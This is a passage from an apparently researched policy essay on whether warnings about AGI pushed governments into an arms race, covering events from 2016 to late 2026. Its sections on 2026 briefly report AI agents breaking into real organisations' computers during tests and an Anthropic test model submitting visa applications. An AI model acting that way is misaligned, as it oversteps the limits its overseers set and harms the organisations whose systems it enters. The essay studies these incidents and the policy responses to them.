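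Replicator was part of an arms race, but its goal was to supply more drones. Shulman and Armstrong had thought such weapons much less important than an intelligence explosion. A government that accepted the 2023 warnings and decided to seek dominance would have had little reason to start with drones.

Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 comes closer to what the ignition argument predicts. It required defence and intelligence agencies to adopt the most advanced AI faster and to help protect American laboratories from foreign spies. It also gave the AI Safety Institute a leading part in testing models for dangerous abilities. Biden had commissioned the memorandum in Executive Order 14110, so his main act of restraint led within a year to a document that treated frontier AI as a source of national power. The memorandum still left companies to decide what to build and when.

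### Other possible causes

The release of ChatGPT only four months before the letter makes it hard to isolate the effect of the warnings. Jean-Pierre said in early May that Biden had been "extensively briefed on ChatGPT and knows how it works", as PBS's *White House holds news briefing as Biden plans to meet with Congress* reports. British ministers mentioned ChatGPT in April when they explained why the country needed its own AI capability. Officials could use the chatbot themselves, which gave them a reason to think about AI apart from warnings such as Hinton's.

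Competition with China was also already under way. The United States had imposed its main chip controls in October 2022, and the 2023 rules mostly closed gaps in them. The later rules should therefore not be counted as an effect of the warnings, although fear of AGI may have strengthened support for them.

These confounders weaken the claim that the warnings produced the safety institutes more than the claim that they did not start a race. If governments created the institutes because of ChatGPT, the warnings may have had little effect in either direction. Defenders of the ignition argument would have to argue that the warnings pushed states towards racing during these 18 months but something stronger held them back. That is possible, but officials' statements show little sign of it.

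A slow response is harder to rule out. The United States began its bomb project 29 months after its government was alerted, and the Soviet Union about 40 months after. Counting from the extinction statement, the same delays would have ended in October 2025 and September 2026, so a list that stops in November 2024 is too short to rule out a race on that timescale. Still, the early steps differed in direction as well as speed. Roosevelt's first response was a small grant for work towards a chain reaction, while the first new money after the 2023 warnings went largely to testing and supervision.

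### The reversal of 2025

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed an order that made it American policy to sustain and enhance the country's "global AI dominance". In February France hosted the successor to the Bletchley meeting, now called the AI Action Summit. Whittlestone writes in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* that the change between the two summits perhaps best illustrates how far political interest in safety had fallen. She quotes JD Vance, the American vice-president, who said in Paris, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety."

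Vance spoke instead about opportunity and warned against heavy regulation. China signed the closing statement, but the United States and Britain refused. A few days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and narrowed its focus to threats such as crime and weapons.

Whittlestone lists three possible explanations for the decline: new governments, other urgent priorities and a stronger sense of competition. Judging by the dates, the change of government is the most likely explanation for the repeal of Biden's executive order on AI. In December 2023, about a month after Biden signed the order, Trump promised to cancel it, and the Republican Party repeated the promise in its July 2024 platform. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on the same day as the repeal, so the release cannot have caused the repeal, though it may have made Vance's remarks three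 weeks later more forceful.

The Republican platform is also evidence against the idea that the warnings had a delayed effect. The party complained that Biden's executive order on AI held back innovation and imposed left-wing ideas on the technology. It did not argue that AGI was too powerful to leave to China. Its complaints were ordinary objections to regulation that Republicans could have made without having heard of the extinction statement.

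A change of government explains less of the shift in Europe. France had chosen the summit's new name in 2024, before the American election. Von der Leyen was still in office, but in Paris she said that the AI race was far from over and announced a plan to raise €200 billion of investment. She had already promoted both safety and supercomputers in 2023, so her emphasis changed more than her position. The shift probably owed more to Europe's fear of falling behind commercially than to Hinton's warnings about extinction.

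### Two readings of the same events

On one reading, the 2023 warnings were as fair a test as we are likely to get of whether alerting governments to AGI would start a race, and they did not start one. Some of the most respected scientists in the field, supported by the companies building the technology, told governments that AI might be as dangerous as nuclear war. Governments responded by setting up institutes, introducing reporting rules and holding a summit that included China. Britain moved money from building national AI capability to safety. The United States turned towards seeking dominance in AI only later, under leaders who played down the danger. By this account, the people who kept quiet before 2023 had misjudged how officials would react.

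The opposing reading is that officials learned that AI was both powerful and dangerous, but later lost sight of the danger. Comparing AI with nuclear weapons presents it to governments as a matter of national survival, and few governments leave such matters to others for long. Trump could cancel Biden's reporting rules with one signature, but the supercomputers and the habit of treating AI as a strategic asset remained. The American AI safety institute had been set up to study the technology's dangers. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and its new duties included assessing the AI of foreign adversaries.

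The second reading explains well why so little of the restraint survived, but it assumes that hearing the warnings made officials want to race. If so, the officials who took the warnings most seriously should later have been the keenest to race, yet in the public record these are mostly different people. Sunak and Guterres cited the warnings and asked for international cooperation. Vance told the Paris audience that AI would never replace human beings, which is hard to reconcile with a belief in AGI. Sullivan fits best, since he feared a catastrophe and still wanted the United States to win, but he had begun planning for AGI the year before the letters appeared.

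## How governments reacted to demonstrated capabilities

Officials who heard the 2023 warnings had to take scientists' word for dangers that existing AI did not yet pose. A demonstration requires less trust because officials can see what a machine has done. If demonstrations are enough to make governments race, keeping quiet about AGI could at most have delayed a race until the first demonstration that impressed them.

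### AlphaGo and China's plan of 2017

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go by four games to one. Many experts had expected this to take another decade, because Go has too many positions for a computer to search them all. In May 2017 a stronger version won all three games against Ke Jie, the Chinese player then ranked first in the world.

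Two months later, China's State Council published its New Generation AI Development Plan. The plan called for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It also set a 2030 target for the core AI industry of more than 1 trillion yuan, about $150 billion at the time.

Kai-Fu Lee, an investor and former head of Google China, popularised the idea that AlphaGo prompted this plan. In a 2018 book he called the matches China's "Sputnik moment" and said more than 280 million people in China watched the games against Lee Sedol. Two professors who had advised the Chinese government gave the New York Times a similar account in 2017. Chinese military thinkers also held a workshop on what the Lee Sedol match meant for command decisions in war.

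The Chinese government was interested in AI before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. In March 2015 Robin Li, the head of the search company Baidu, proposed a state-backed "China Brain" project, and that July a national policy on the internet economy listed AI among its priorities. By March 2017 the science minister had told reporters that officials were drafting a national AI plan, so Ke Jie's defeat by AlphaGo that May cannot have prompted it. The published plan does not mention AlphaGo. Lee's defeat probably made an existing policy more urgent and easier to fund, but without the internal drafts it is hard to say by how much.

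Some analysts think American government reports also shaped China's plan. In October 2016 the White House published a report on the future of AI, along with the research strategy from the task force that Jason Matheny had co-chaired. According to the plan, the major developed countries treat AI as a way to strengthen their competitiveness and security, and have been issuing their own plans. This is better documentary evidence for the influence of the American reports than the plan offers for that of AlphaGo, but it doesn't show that the drafters copied anything.

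If the analysts are right, a man who had written about human extinction helped produce a White House report that encouraged China's AI programme. That would count against the view that talking to governments is harmless. But the report said that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI should have little impact on current policy. A Chinese official who read it would have learned that the US government valued AI and had spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified research in 2015, but not that it wanted to build AGI.

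The link between a demonstration and a government's response is better documented in South Korea. Two days after AlphaGo's last game in Seoul, the government announced about 1 trillion won ($860 million) for AI research over five years. President Park Geun-hye said the country was lucky to have had the "AlphaGo shock" before it was too late. The money was meant to help South Korea catch up in the AI industry and was not seen as a bid for world domination.

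### DeepSeek's R1 and Washington

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasoned through problems step by step and came close to OpenAI's best public model on several tests of mathematics and programming. A week later DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in one day. That evening Trump called R1 "a wake-up call for our industries" and said they had to focus on competing to win. He also welcomed the prospect of cheaper AI.

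R1 plainly caused those remarks, but its effect on policy is harder to establish. The day after the release, Trump announced Stargate, a privately funded plan to spend $500 billion on data centres, but such a venture takes months to arrange. He signed his order on AI dominance on 23 January, before the markets reacted. The measures taken in response to DeepSeek were narrower. The US Navy and several states banned the app, members of Congress proposed keeping it off all federal devices, and a House committee investigated the company. In April the Commerce Department required a licence to sell China the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export controls.

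The administration began to loosen these controls that summer, when it reversed its position on the H20. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, it agreed to let the company sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. A government that thought R1 had started a race to superintelligence would hardly have agreed to let its rival buy better chips eleven months later.

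Part of the alarm came from a misunderstanding. DeepSeek had put the cost of training the model underlying R1 at about $5.6 million, and many people took this for the whole cost, but it covered only the final training run and left out earlier research and the purchase of the chips. As in the missile race of the 1950s, Americans reacted to a real rival whose position they had misjudged. Some argued that a cheap Chinese model proved the chip controls had failed, while Dario Amodei argued that it made the controls more important.

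DeepSeek was a private company funded by a hedge fund, but officials in Washington treated its success as China's. This shows how a product of a race between companies can be mistaken for evidence of a race between states.

### The alarms of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company offered it only to selected organisations, largely so that they could repair their own systems. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the chairman of the Federal Reserve reportedly called in the heads of large American banks to discuss the danger. This response was defensive, since the banks needed to protect themselves whatever China was doing.

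Over the following months, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) broke into the computers of real organisations. In the best-known case, in July, agents built on OpenAI's models entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test. Two days after OpenAI disclosed its role, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful AI systems, with fines of $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

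The timing makes the link between the break-in and the bill unusually clear, though Lieu had been working on AI legislation for years and had put forward another bill in April. But the Kill Switch Act might not have covered the break-in that prompted it. The bill applies to systems that a company offers to others and to incidents outside structured testing, but the break-in began during a test of a model that OpenAI had not released.

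In September the heads of the leading companies added their own warnings. On the 12th Amodei called on the industry to pace its development of frontier AI and admit outside evaluators, and Altman said he agreed. Rendall and colleagues cite a report from two days later in which Trump said that reining in AI required only a smart president. It is therefore hard to tell whether that autumn's measures were a response to the break-ins or to what executives said about them. The table lists signs of racing and of restraint.

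| Area | Signs of racing | Signs of restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of development | Trump says in late September that the country will not be "putting on brakes" | He tells Asian and Pacific leaders on 19 November that "we have to be careful" |
| American companies | On 4 October Trump creates the Super Intelligence Force to keep America in the lead | On 29 September six companies accept internal controls and outside audits in a voluntary White House accord |
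| China | On 16 November the Commerce Department restricts Chinese firms' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres | On 25 September the two governments announce an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents |
| Armed forces | The Pentagon's AI office says that it seeks "decisive military superiority" | Bessent says that Trump and Xi have agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions |
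| Congress | Leaders of both parties support adding chip restrictions to the defence bill | More than two dozen House members join a new AI safety caucus |

Not all the entries deserve equal weight. The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding," but courts cannot enforce it. The caucus cannot pass a bill by itself. The chip rule is binding, but it followed a suspected Chinese espionage case involving Nvidia's chief executive and one of the company's customers. Lau and colleagues link the push for stricter controls to that scandal, not to anything an AI system had done.

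Several entries use the word "superintelligence", or "SI", in a way that could mislead readers looking for signs of a race to AGI. Trump prefers the term to "artificial intelligence", and an executive order requires federal agencies to adopt it. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reports that, under guidance to the Marine Corps, the new term covers the same technologies as the legal definition of AI. The Pentagon's office kept its existing programmes when it changed its name in November. Official papers that promise superiority through superintelligence may therefore refer to software for sorting drone footage. Such papers would have been strong evidence in 2024 that officials believed in AGI, but since the change of terms they show very little unless the writer explains what the system is supposed to do.

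### What the dialogue has produced

AI was already on the agenda when American and Chinese officials prepared for the September summit in Washington (CNA, *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'*, 2026). After the summit, the White House said that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). It is unclear how strongly Trump supported the idea. At the time of the summit, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). On 29 September, he said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI (Cybernews, *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*).

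Bessent explained the dialogue's purpose more fully in New York on 10 November. He said it should guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings between the two countries. He expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. They would also have a direct channel for reporting serious incidents to each other. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' terms, this is a plan to share information about accidents, which need not reveal how capable either side is.

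Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said on television that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account was more general. The state news agency said Xi had told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Neither account explains how one side would check what the other's weapons do.

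A country can also keep a promise to leave people in charge of weapons while racing to build AI as fast as it likes. Rendall and colleagues doubt that such promises would bind every nuclear power. They cite as a precedent the Soviet "dead hand" system for automating the decision to launch, and think automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground.

The ignition argument predicts that a government alarmed by its rival's AI will try to outbuild it. The United States and China both wanted to lead in AI, but they also chose to talk. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved, and that the leaders expected to meet again in Miami in December. Their willingness to keep meeting makes it more likely that a false report about the other side would reach someone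 able to correct it, though it does not prove that either government would give up an advantage.

### What the Force has done

The Super Intelligence Force is a task force of officials, although its name suggests a crash programme and Trump had said he would model it on the Space Force, a branch of the armed forces that he founded in his first term. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and its other leaders come from the Pentagon, the Federal Trade Commission and the office that manages the federal workforce. In his announcement, which ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) prints in full, Trump told the Force to make sure that America keeps leading the world and to deal with consumers, religious organisations and AI companies. He described the Force as following from the accord and did not mention any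 break-in.

The Force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) says this began a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle the technology. The members commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biological risks and the control of AI models. They discussed no new laws or rules. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to build a system for laboratories to give the government early warning of break-ins and other failures.

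The Force's work reflects the break-ins more clearly than Trump's announcement did. Its first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, and the Force's leaders told companies that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate correction. The Justice Department has set up its own task force to coordinate with Clayton's. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes its purpose as protecting American leadership against misuse by foreign states and criminals, and advising on laws that promote innovation without burdensome regulation.

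None of this amounts to a state project. The Force has not set a date for AGI, and companies still decide what to build. Other offices manage public spending, including the Energy Department's Genesis Mission for AI in science. But a body that collects early reports of what the laboratories' newest models can do would help a president who later wanted to take charge of those laboratories. The reporting duties that Biden imposed in 2023 would have helped in the same way.

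### Danger as a reason to come first

Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", because coming second would increase the dangers from America's adversaries and being first would help the country deal with them (Townhall, *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar*, 2026). Bessent made a similar argument after the Shenzhen meeting, when he called the American laboratories' lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

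Clayton accepts the danger and gives it as a reason to hurry, unlike the half-informed official people feared before 2023, who would see AGI's power and miss its danger. The model by Abraham and colleagues helps show why a warning might fail to restrain him. In their game, a disaster reduces both countries' payoffs by the same amount no matter which builds AGI. With payoffs of 100 for the winner and 40 for the loser, and a shared loss of 20 from a disaster, mutual restraint was worth 70 and accelerating alone only 62.

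Suppose instead that American officials expect a loss of 20 if China comes first but only 5 if America does. If America alone accelerates, it has a 70 per cent chance of an outcome worth 95 and a 30 per cent chance of one worth 20. That averages 72.5, more than the 70 it gets if both countries hold back. If China accelerates, America averages 57.5 by doing the same and 42.5 by holding back. America therefore does better by accelerating in either case. If Chinese officials think the same way about America, both countries accelerate and both average 57.5. Both sides take the danger into account, but each believes it is smaller if its own country comes first.

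Explaining the risk more forcefully to officials like Clayton would not help unless it also showed them that American systems could fail as badly as Chinese ones. The break-ins of 2026 are useful evidence of this, because the systems belonged to American companies that were trying to test them safely. It is not clear that officials have drawn this conclusion. The Force's planned report covers the control of models, but its first purpose is to keep America ahead.

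### Seeing and being told

Governments have sometimes acted on demonstrations of AI when claims alone did not persuade them. In 2016 South Korea announced AI funding within days of the AlphaGo match. The following year, American intelligence officials reportedly dismissed Altman's claim that China had an AGI project. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have well-known products to point to, but they still have not secured the tighter rules they want. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that both repeated their calls for such rules on 30 November.

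Governments seem to have reacted as much to what a demonstration showed as to how impressive it was. AlphaGo and R1 were foreign successes, and officials in Beijing, Seoul and Washington responded with plans for their own industries or limits on the foreign product. The 2026 break-ins were failures of control by domestic companies, and the proposals that followed were for incident reports, audits and powers to shut systems down. Similarly, players in RAND's scenarios who heard of a Chinese project had different worries from those who faced runaway AI agents.

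This pattern may be a coincidence, since there are only three cases. They involve different countries and leaders, and people remember them because governments reacted. Neither Deep Blue's victory over the world chess champion in 1997 nor OpenAI's release of GPT-3 in 2020 produced a comparable national response. GPT-3 was a better clue to how AI would develop than a board game, but it was harder for officials to follow.

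It can also be hard to tell a demonstration from a statement. On 2 December three American cybersecurity agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the encryption now in use, but the agencies did not name the affected systems. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that they saw no "immediate and widespread threat", although the National Security Agency told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to encryption that quantum computers cannot break. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) notes that the agencies expect such abilities to reach criminals and foreign adversaries.

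The agencies explicitly gave the discoveries as the reason for their response. But they learned of the discoveries from the companies, and everyone else had to trust the agencies. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that outside experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, though they still advised businesses to adopt new methods quickly. The agencies advised repairing the country's defences, which neither slows AI down nor speeds it up.

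### Kokotajlo's change of mind

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, once believed something close to the ignition argument, that a company announcing AGI milestones would make its rivals accelerate. In 2025 he wrote that he had changed his mind, and that rivals would be racing about as hard as they could regardless. He also expected the Chinese Communist Party to find out what was happening even if the American public did not. He compared this to the Manhattan Project, which the American government kept secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

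He argued against building AGI in secret. If a company tried, he thought, a few dozen people might have to judge whether the system was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and White House officials would decide what to do with it. He wanted companies to publish what their internal systems could do and why they thought those systems were safe. He thought China would mostly learn about the capabilities by spying anyway, and that the safety arguments would not help it build AGI faster.

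Some readers objected that he had considered the wrong rival. American companies probably spy on one another less effectively than the Soviet Union spied on the bomb project, so a published milestone could show them which line of research works and help them raise money. One reply was that investors and people in the industry mostly know already, while the public and most of the government can dismiss rumours as hype until a credible source confirms them. If so, secrecy keeps the news from the people most able to impose restraint but does little to keep it from competitors.

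The Soviet case supports Kokotajlo's view of espionage, because spies' reports moved Stalin's government to act when its own scientists had not. His claim that rivals will race as hard as they can fits less well with 2025 and 2026, when American officials approved chip sales to China. Rendall and colleagues also think that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". Kokotajlo could answer that his forecast was about the period when AGI is almost ready, which has not come, so the restraint seen so far cannot refute it.

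Kokotajlo's argument about secret projects also applies less to the silence of 2013 than it seems to. A company about to build AGI has plans and results for spies to steal. Tomasik's friend wanted to keep governments from taking an idea seriously, when no laboratory had such a system to hide. Someone could accept Kokotajlo's whole argument and still think early writers were right to be careful.

### What an earlier warning could still change

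If demonstrations would have alerted governments anyway, silence could have delayed a race only until those demonstrations happened. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol about 27 months after Tomasik passed on his friend's warning. ChatGPT, which led officials to talk about AGI itself, came out nearly nine years after the warning. Silence in 2013 might therefore have delayed a race by two to nine years, depending on which demonstration would have been enough to alert governments. By the time of the open letter in March 2023, both demonstrations had happened, so silence could have caused almost no further delay.

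The fear was justified only if a warning could also persuade a government to act without a demonstration to support it. The reported dismissal of Altman's claim and Roosevelt's slow response to Einstein suggest that this was difficult. Warnings that came before a demonstration were more likely to be ignored than to start a race, though one that reached an unusually receptive official could have been an exception.

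Warnings may have had more effect on what officials did after the demonstrations. Bessent's aims for the dialogue with China included testing models before release and keeping humans in control, both of which had been on the international agenda since Bletchley. In November 2024 Biden and Xi had agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, so the agreement Bessent described in 2026 extended an existing one. If governments had heard no warnings before agents began breaking into computers, they would have had to come up with such proposals during a crisis.

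We can't know whether officials would have come up with ideas such as human control without early warnings. An official who sees an AI system escape from a test can think of human control unprompted, and diplomats had been discussing autonomous weapons since before AlphaGo. Clayton's argument for being first shows that years of warnings did not displace the older habit of thinking about rivals. The case for early warning is strongest for work that takes years, such as training people to test models and finding ways to verify an agreement with China. Officials who wait for a demonstration before starting this work may not finish it in time.

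## Calls for an American AGI project and what the government built

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on safety at OpenAI until that spring, published *Situational Awareness*, a long series of essays on the approach of superintelligence. In it he told the public that AGI would decide the balance of power, which Tomasik's friend had warned against doing in 2013. Five months later a congressional commission asked Congress to fund a national AGI project. Most people who raised the alarm earlier had asked governments for restraint, chips or lighter rules. Aschenbrenner and the commission asked the American government to race, so its response is a good test of the third link in the ignition argument, the state project.

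### Aschenbrenner's forecast

In the chapter *The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicts that the United States will have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He offers this mainly as a forecast, and expects it to happen whether people like it or not.

He compares AI to Covid. In late February 2020 few people in authority took the pandemic seriously, yet within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than 10 per cent of GDP. He expects AI to improve in leaps until scientists, executives and officials agree that AGI is close. A frightening demonstration, such as an AI that hacks critical systems by itself, would then bring in the security agencies. The discovery that Chinese spies had infiltrated the American laboratories might do the same.

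Aschenbrenner doubts that the government would literally nationalise the companies. He imagines something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or a joint venture between the laboratories, the cloud companies and the state. The leading laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily, a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would pay trillions of dollars for chips and electricity. He thinks private firms cannot keep out a determined foreign intelligence service, and that no chief executive should control something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal.

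He argues that if the project is inevitable, officials should start early, because they will need a couple of years to secure the laboratories and understand the technology. He shares the view that states will race regardless of warnings, so he sees no benefit in silence.

His deadline has not passed, but the AI break-ins of 2026 look much like the demonstrations he had in mind, and the government responded with a task force and a voluntary accord. He could reply that the agents did not damage critical systems, and that the government was also slow to act in 1939.

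### Whether a lead buys safety

Aschenbrenner argues for racing partly on safety grounds. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, he says that a country two years ahead of its rival can delay six months to make sure it can control its AI without losing its lead, while a country only two months ahead probably won't delay. Bostrom had made the same point about developers in general.

He expects the lead to matter militarily too, and uses the 1991 Gulf War as his example. The American-led coalition had weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced than Iraq's, and it destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition had 292 dead, compared with 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqi dead. If superintelligence compressed decades of military research into a few years, a lead of a year or two could be as decisive. He considers a treaty fanciful, because a government that took AI seriously enough to fear it would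 also see that a few months' delay might leave it behind for good.

The 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues partly supports him. In that model, the leader can maintain a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity between the teams, so a longer lead makes the race safer if nothing else changes. But a national project would probably change other things. Suppose it doubled the American lead from 0.2 to 0.4, but also alarmed China enough to raise enmity from 0.5 to 1. The leader's safety level would stay at 0.4 and the chance of disaster at 60 per cent. If China also sped up in response, the lead would shrink and the danger would grow.

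Aschenbrenner wrote that American companies had bet far more on AI than any Chinese effort had, and that China would mount a formidable challenge "if and when" its leaders woke up to AGI. He did not claim that China was already racing. He thought China could catch up by building power stations and data centres faster than the United States and by stealing American algorithms. One objection to his argument is that an American crash programme would very likely alert China's leaders to AGI. He would answer that they will wake up to it anyway as the technology advances.

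*Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, takes the objection further. It argues that *Situational Awareness* makes the dangerous world it describes more likely by teaching readers to see AI as a matter of national security rather than a danger to all of humanity. The essay draws on the work of Nathan Sears, who blamed the same way of thinking for the failure to remove existential threats in the twentieth century. The argument is plausible, but it holds only if some government was persuaded to see AI this way and acted on it.

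Another critic accepted most of Aschenbrenner's premises but still doubted that a project would follow. Electricity, steel and computing are essential to modern armies, yet the American government buys them from private suppliers and keeps secret only the last few steps of making a weapon. Nuclear weapons are unusual in that the state controls almost the whole chain of production. If AGI turns out to be a general input like electricity, which becomes a weapon only after someone adds secret data and tools, the government can keep buying it from private companies. The best reply is that a trained model, unlike a power grid, is a file that a spy could copy, and the copy would contain most of what a vast data centre had taken months to produce.

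### A commission asks for a Manhattan Project

Congress set up the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) in 2000 to advise it on how trade with China affects security. The USCC's *2024 Report to Congress*, published on 19 November 2024, calls on Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. This is the first of the report's 32 recommendations. All 12 commissioners, from both parties, voted to approve the report.

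They asked for two measures. Congress would give the executive branch the authority and money to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would give the AI industry's supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority in American defence procurement, which requires suppliers to fill the government's orders before anyone else's. A project with that rating could get scarce chips ahead of commercial customers.

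Commissioner Michael Kuiken said in Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) that the work would have to run through contracts with AI companies, and that the USCC had left the details to the executive branch. Another commissioner, Jacob Helberg, suggested quicker permits for data centres as one way the government and companies could work together, according to ThePrint. Both men were describing a programme in which private firms, rather than a government laboratory like Los Alamos, would do most of the building.

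The commissioners offered little evidence about China to support their proposal. The report's introduction describes heavy subsidies and a drive for self-sufficiency and global dominance in several industries, including AI, chips, aviation, batteries and robotics. This is evidence of industrial ambition, but Helberg went further and told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI.

Garrison Lovely, a journalist who covers the AI industry, searched all 793 pages for support for Helberg's claim and reported finding none. He said AGI appeared only a few times, always where the commissioners urged the United States to build it. He also found elementary mistakes, including references to "ChatGPT-3," a product that never existed, and a description of OpenAI as a model. The USCC's definition of AGI was also muddled. It covered systems "as good as or better than" humans but also required them to surpass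 the sharpest minds at every task, so it was unclear when a project to build AGI would be finished.

One reader thought Lovely had made too much of the mistakes, since people can confuse product names and still be right that AGI would matter enormously. The same reader objected that China's 2017 plan, which Lovely had cited to show ordinary industrial aims, is weak evidence of what its leaders privately wanted seven years later. Both points are fair. The commissioners had also received classified briefings and could put sensitive findings in a classified annex, so they may have had evidence that they left out of the public report. But Helberg made his claim in public, and readers could not check it, much as Americans in the late 1950s could not check claims of a missile gap.

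Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, opposed any race to AGI. Tegmark (2024), in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, called it a "suicide race", because nobody knows how to control a system that is better than people at AI research and can therefore improve itself. He wanted the United States instead to strengthen its industry and defences with AI tools built for particular purposes. He also accused the commissioners of scientific fraud for suggesting that AGI was almost certainly controllable. That accusation seems excessive, since the recommendation does not discuss control. But the omission is still a serious fault. The heads of the leading laboratories had compared AI's dangers to nuclear war eighteen months earlier, yet the panel of officials recommended a race to AGI without mentioning what might go wrong.

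The USCC's recommendation is the closest case in the public record to what people feared before 2023, although the commission can only advise. An official body heard about AGI's power, seems to have taken in little of the danger, and recommended a race based on weak evidence about a rival.

### A Manhattan Project for safety

In May 2023, between the open letter and the extinction statement, the economist Samuel Hammond had used the same comparison to argue for safety measures instead. In *We Need a Manhattan Project for AI Safety*, published in Politico, he proposed that the government bring the leading AI companies together to disclose their plans in confidence and agree on safety rules, partly to stop them from racing one another. The government would also build highly secure data centres, cut off from the internet, where the companies would have to train and test their most dangerous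 models.

Hammond's proposal would meet several of the criteria for a state project, since officials would own the buildings, hold the secrets and decide which work needed supervision. It would not meet the criterion of purpose at first, but its purpose could change, and a later president who wanted to race would inherit secure data centres and laboratories used to cooperating with each other. Hammond could answer that without the project, the same president would have to improvise, with less security and less knowledge of how to control the models.

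By 2025 other writers were planning for a government AGI project that might happen whether or not it was wise. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* considers a scenario in which the government controls AGI development and proposes seven features to make it less dangerous. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), the result of a year-long investigation into how the country could set up and protect such a programme, concluded that Chinese intelligence had almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. It also cited the USCC's recommendation, which had offered little evidence about China, as a sign of growing demand for government involvement.

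### What Congress did

Congress has not created the programme that the USCC asked for, and in 2025 the commissioners gave other subjects more prominence. The USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) opens with a call for a new agency to enforce sanctions and export controls. Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) began its account of the report with quantum computing and the Space Force.

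In November 2026 the USCC's commissioners made 30 recommendations, mainly on AI, chips and data security, according to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026). The summary of topics for the USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) mentions the layers of technology AI depends on, but not AGI. The USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a research paper from that March, does repeat the 2024 definition of AGI, but it is about factories. It argues that freely available Chinese models need less computing power to deploy, and that using them across Chinese industry produces valuable data, so American chip controls may miss an important source of China's strength.

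Members of Congress were also worried about cheap Chinese models. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American businesses already use them widely and that the United States has no open-weight competitor at the price and quality the market wants. The chairmen compared this to the spread of Huawei's telephone equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was affordable and worked. Their first group of recommendations is headed "Build the American Alternative". A secret AGI project would be very unlikely to produce an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

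Recent legislation that mentions AGI is cautious about it. The defence act for 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025, required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee to study the direction of advanced AI, including AGI, and what adversaries are doing in the field. In September 2025, the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would make companies submit advanced AI to government testing and have officials prepare options for preventing or managing superintelligence, possibly including nationalisation. A project begun under such a bill would be motivated by fear of the technology itself.

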